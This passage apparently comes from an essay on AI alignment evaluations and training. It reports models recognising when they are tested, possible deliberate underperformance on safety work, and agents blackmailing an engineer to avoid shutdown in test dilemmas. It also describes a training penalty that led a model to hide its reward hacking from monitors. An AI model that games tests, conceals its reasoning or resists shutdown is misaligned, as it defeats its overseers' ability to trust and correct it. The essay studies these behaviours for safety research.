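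In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%, so some features of the simulation must have indicated to the models that they were being tested. After OpenAI removed every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so the awareness expressed in its reasoning does not explain the improvement.

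Astra's better results could also come from recognising tests without writing that it had. By the formula, a model as badly behaved as GPT-5.6 Sol would need to recognise about 53% of the replayed tasks to halve its serious flags, and more than 98% of the honeypot problems to bring its attack rate below 1%. The honeypot figure is more plausible than it looks, because the set-up is artificial and Astra is capable. It seems less likely that Astra silently recognised half of the replayed tasks, which came from real work. OpenAI also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to tell the real conversations from the replayed ones, and it picked Astra's replayed version as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. This suggests the simulation is fairly realistic, but Astra may notice things that GPT-5.6 Sol misses.

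In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. The score was misleading because the model had detected that it was being tested.

RL may itself encourage "metagaming", OpenAI's word for reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the scenario in the prompt. OpenAI believes such reasoning is useful in many kinds of task, and RL will reinforce it if working out what a grader rewards raises the score. Written metagaming rose slightly during Astra's training, by amounts that varied between datasets. Astra's system card advises treating tests in which metagaming appears like tests whose questions have leaked into the training data.

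### The dispute over Astra's alignment

OpenAI launched Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". Transformer, a publication about AI, called this irresponsible, arguing that OpenAI knew its main evidence for the claim was questionable. Astra recognises tests more often than earlier models and writes down less of its reasoning, so the measured rates of test recognition may be too low. Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as very worried that Astra deliberately does poor work on safety tasks it dislikes. The UK AI Security Institute had looked for unprompted sabotage of safety research and found none.

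Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, made a different objection. He was not encouraged that specific kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate to about zero, because it looked to him like "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI suppressing particular problems but leaving the drives behind them in place.

The pattern of results gives this some support. Astra's rate fell to zero on the honeypot and the message board, which both resemble the Hugging Face incident. Serious flags fell by about half in the replayed Codex tasks, which cover a much wider range of behaviour. A general change in the model's inclinations might have produced a more even improvement. However, the tests also differ in difficulty and in how clearly they define a failure, so some unevenness is likely anyway.

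Greenblatt's reasoning also has a limit, because a real repair would bring the honeypot rate to zero too. If critics read a partial fall as incomplete alignment and a fall to zero as concealment, no result could count in Astra's favour. Broad tests that are hard to recognise as tests give better evidence. On those, Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the improvement is modest compared with the headline figures.

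On 9 September 2026, six days after the launch, OpenAI partly conceded to its critics by revising the card. The new version explains which tests OpenAI built after training and how the honeypot related to the training and to the incident. It describes the improvements as "some evidence of generalization", to be read alongside the remaining failures, evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. It adds that the honeypot test covers only two planted services during unusually hard challenges, and that a rate of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

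### Training on the test and training on the reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested which kinds of training carry over to new situations. They began with a known failure of the Claude 4 models, which sometimes committed serious misconduct in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI agent learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. Their main measure is the average rate of misconduct across three such tests, which cover blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

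The team first generated dilemmas that closely resembled the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then tried versions in which the model also explained its ethical reasons, and finally a quite different dataset, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Rate of misconduct |
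|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with ethical reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On the three original tests, the advice data worked as well as the largest set of near-copies with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the model only talked to a user in that data and never had to act. On a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour, training on near-copies did not reduce misconduct, while the model trained on advice did best overall.

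Anthropic saw the same thing in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in Nanda's example, was one of only two that Anthropic trained on near-copies of these tests. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

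The quality of the reasoning in the examples seems to be what matters. The team had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. They think the original failure occurred because safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so in situations it did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. One of their tests supports this explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario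 had a name other than Claude. The explanation also fits the view that failures come from pre-training.

Most of these experiments used SFT because it is quicker to run, but the team reports similar effects when it used the same prompts in RL with suitable rewards. The team also varied the RL safety tasks, which ordinarily consisted of a harmful request in a chat. The altered tasks kept the same request but gave the model longer, more varied instructions and a list of tools it never needed. Adding these tasks, which contributed only variety, made the model improve faster on the three dilemmas. The gain was small but significant.

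### Whether the effect survives reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later RL and grew. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports the opposite for a similar method. The team trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the right action, and another on documents in which they choose the wrong one. A third copy got neither set. All three then went through SFT and RL on maths, code and similar questions.

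On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On realistic chat and agent tests, right and wrong examples showed no consistent difference. In chat, copies given either set of documents were at least as well aligned as the untreated copy, and on one benchmark the documents about misbehaving AIs helped more. One proposed explanation is that either set may make the topic of alignment more prominent to the model.

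Differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. Anthropic's documents described the character it wanted and the reasons for it, while OpenAI's described choices in particular scenarios. Anthropic tested persistence with RL on safety tasks, which rewards the behaviour the documents encourage, while OpenAI deliberately left safety training out. So the documents may give RL a better starting point without their effect lasting through large amounts of unrelated RL, though neither team tested this.

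A third result suggests how documents could help. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about the values they should hold, then fine-tuned them identically, and the models could end up with different values. A set of good examples fits many rules. An agent trained only on examples of asking before deleting files could learn a rule about files, about irreversible actions or about being watched, and the documents may influence which one it learns.

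In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote, in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training tasks that encourage it.

### A penalty that taught silence

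A repair can also make a model mention its misbehavior less often without reducing the misbehavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

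If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The drop in hacking-related words was therefore misleading, because it was much larger than the drop in openly discussed hacks and hid the increase in total hacks.

In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Researchers rarely have such a comparison. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a joint project with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which pressures in a training run make a trait more common, so developers can correct the cause instead of the symptom.

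*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Under that policy, a model may keep planning shortcuts openly in its reasoning, and training has to discourage them through graders that examine the work itself.
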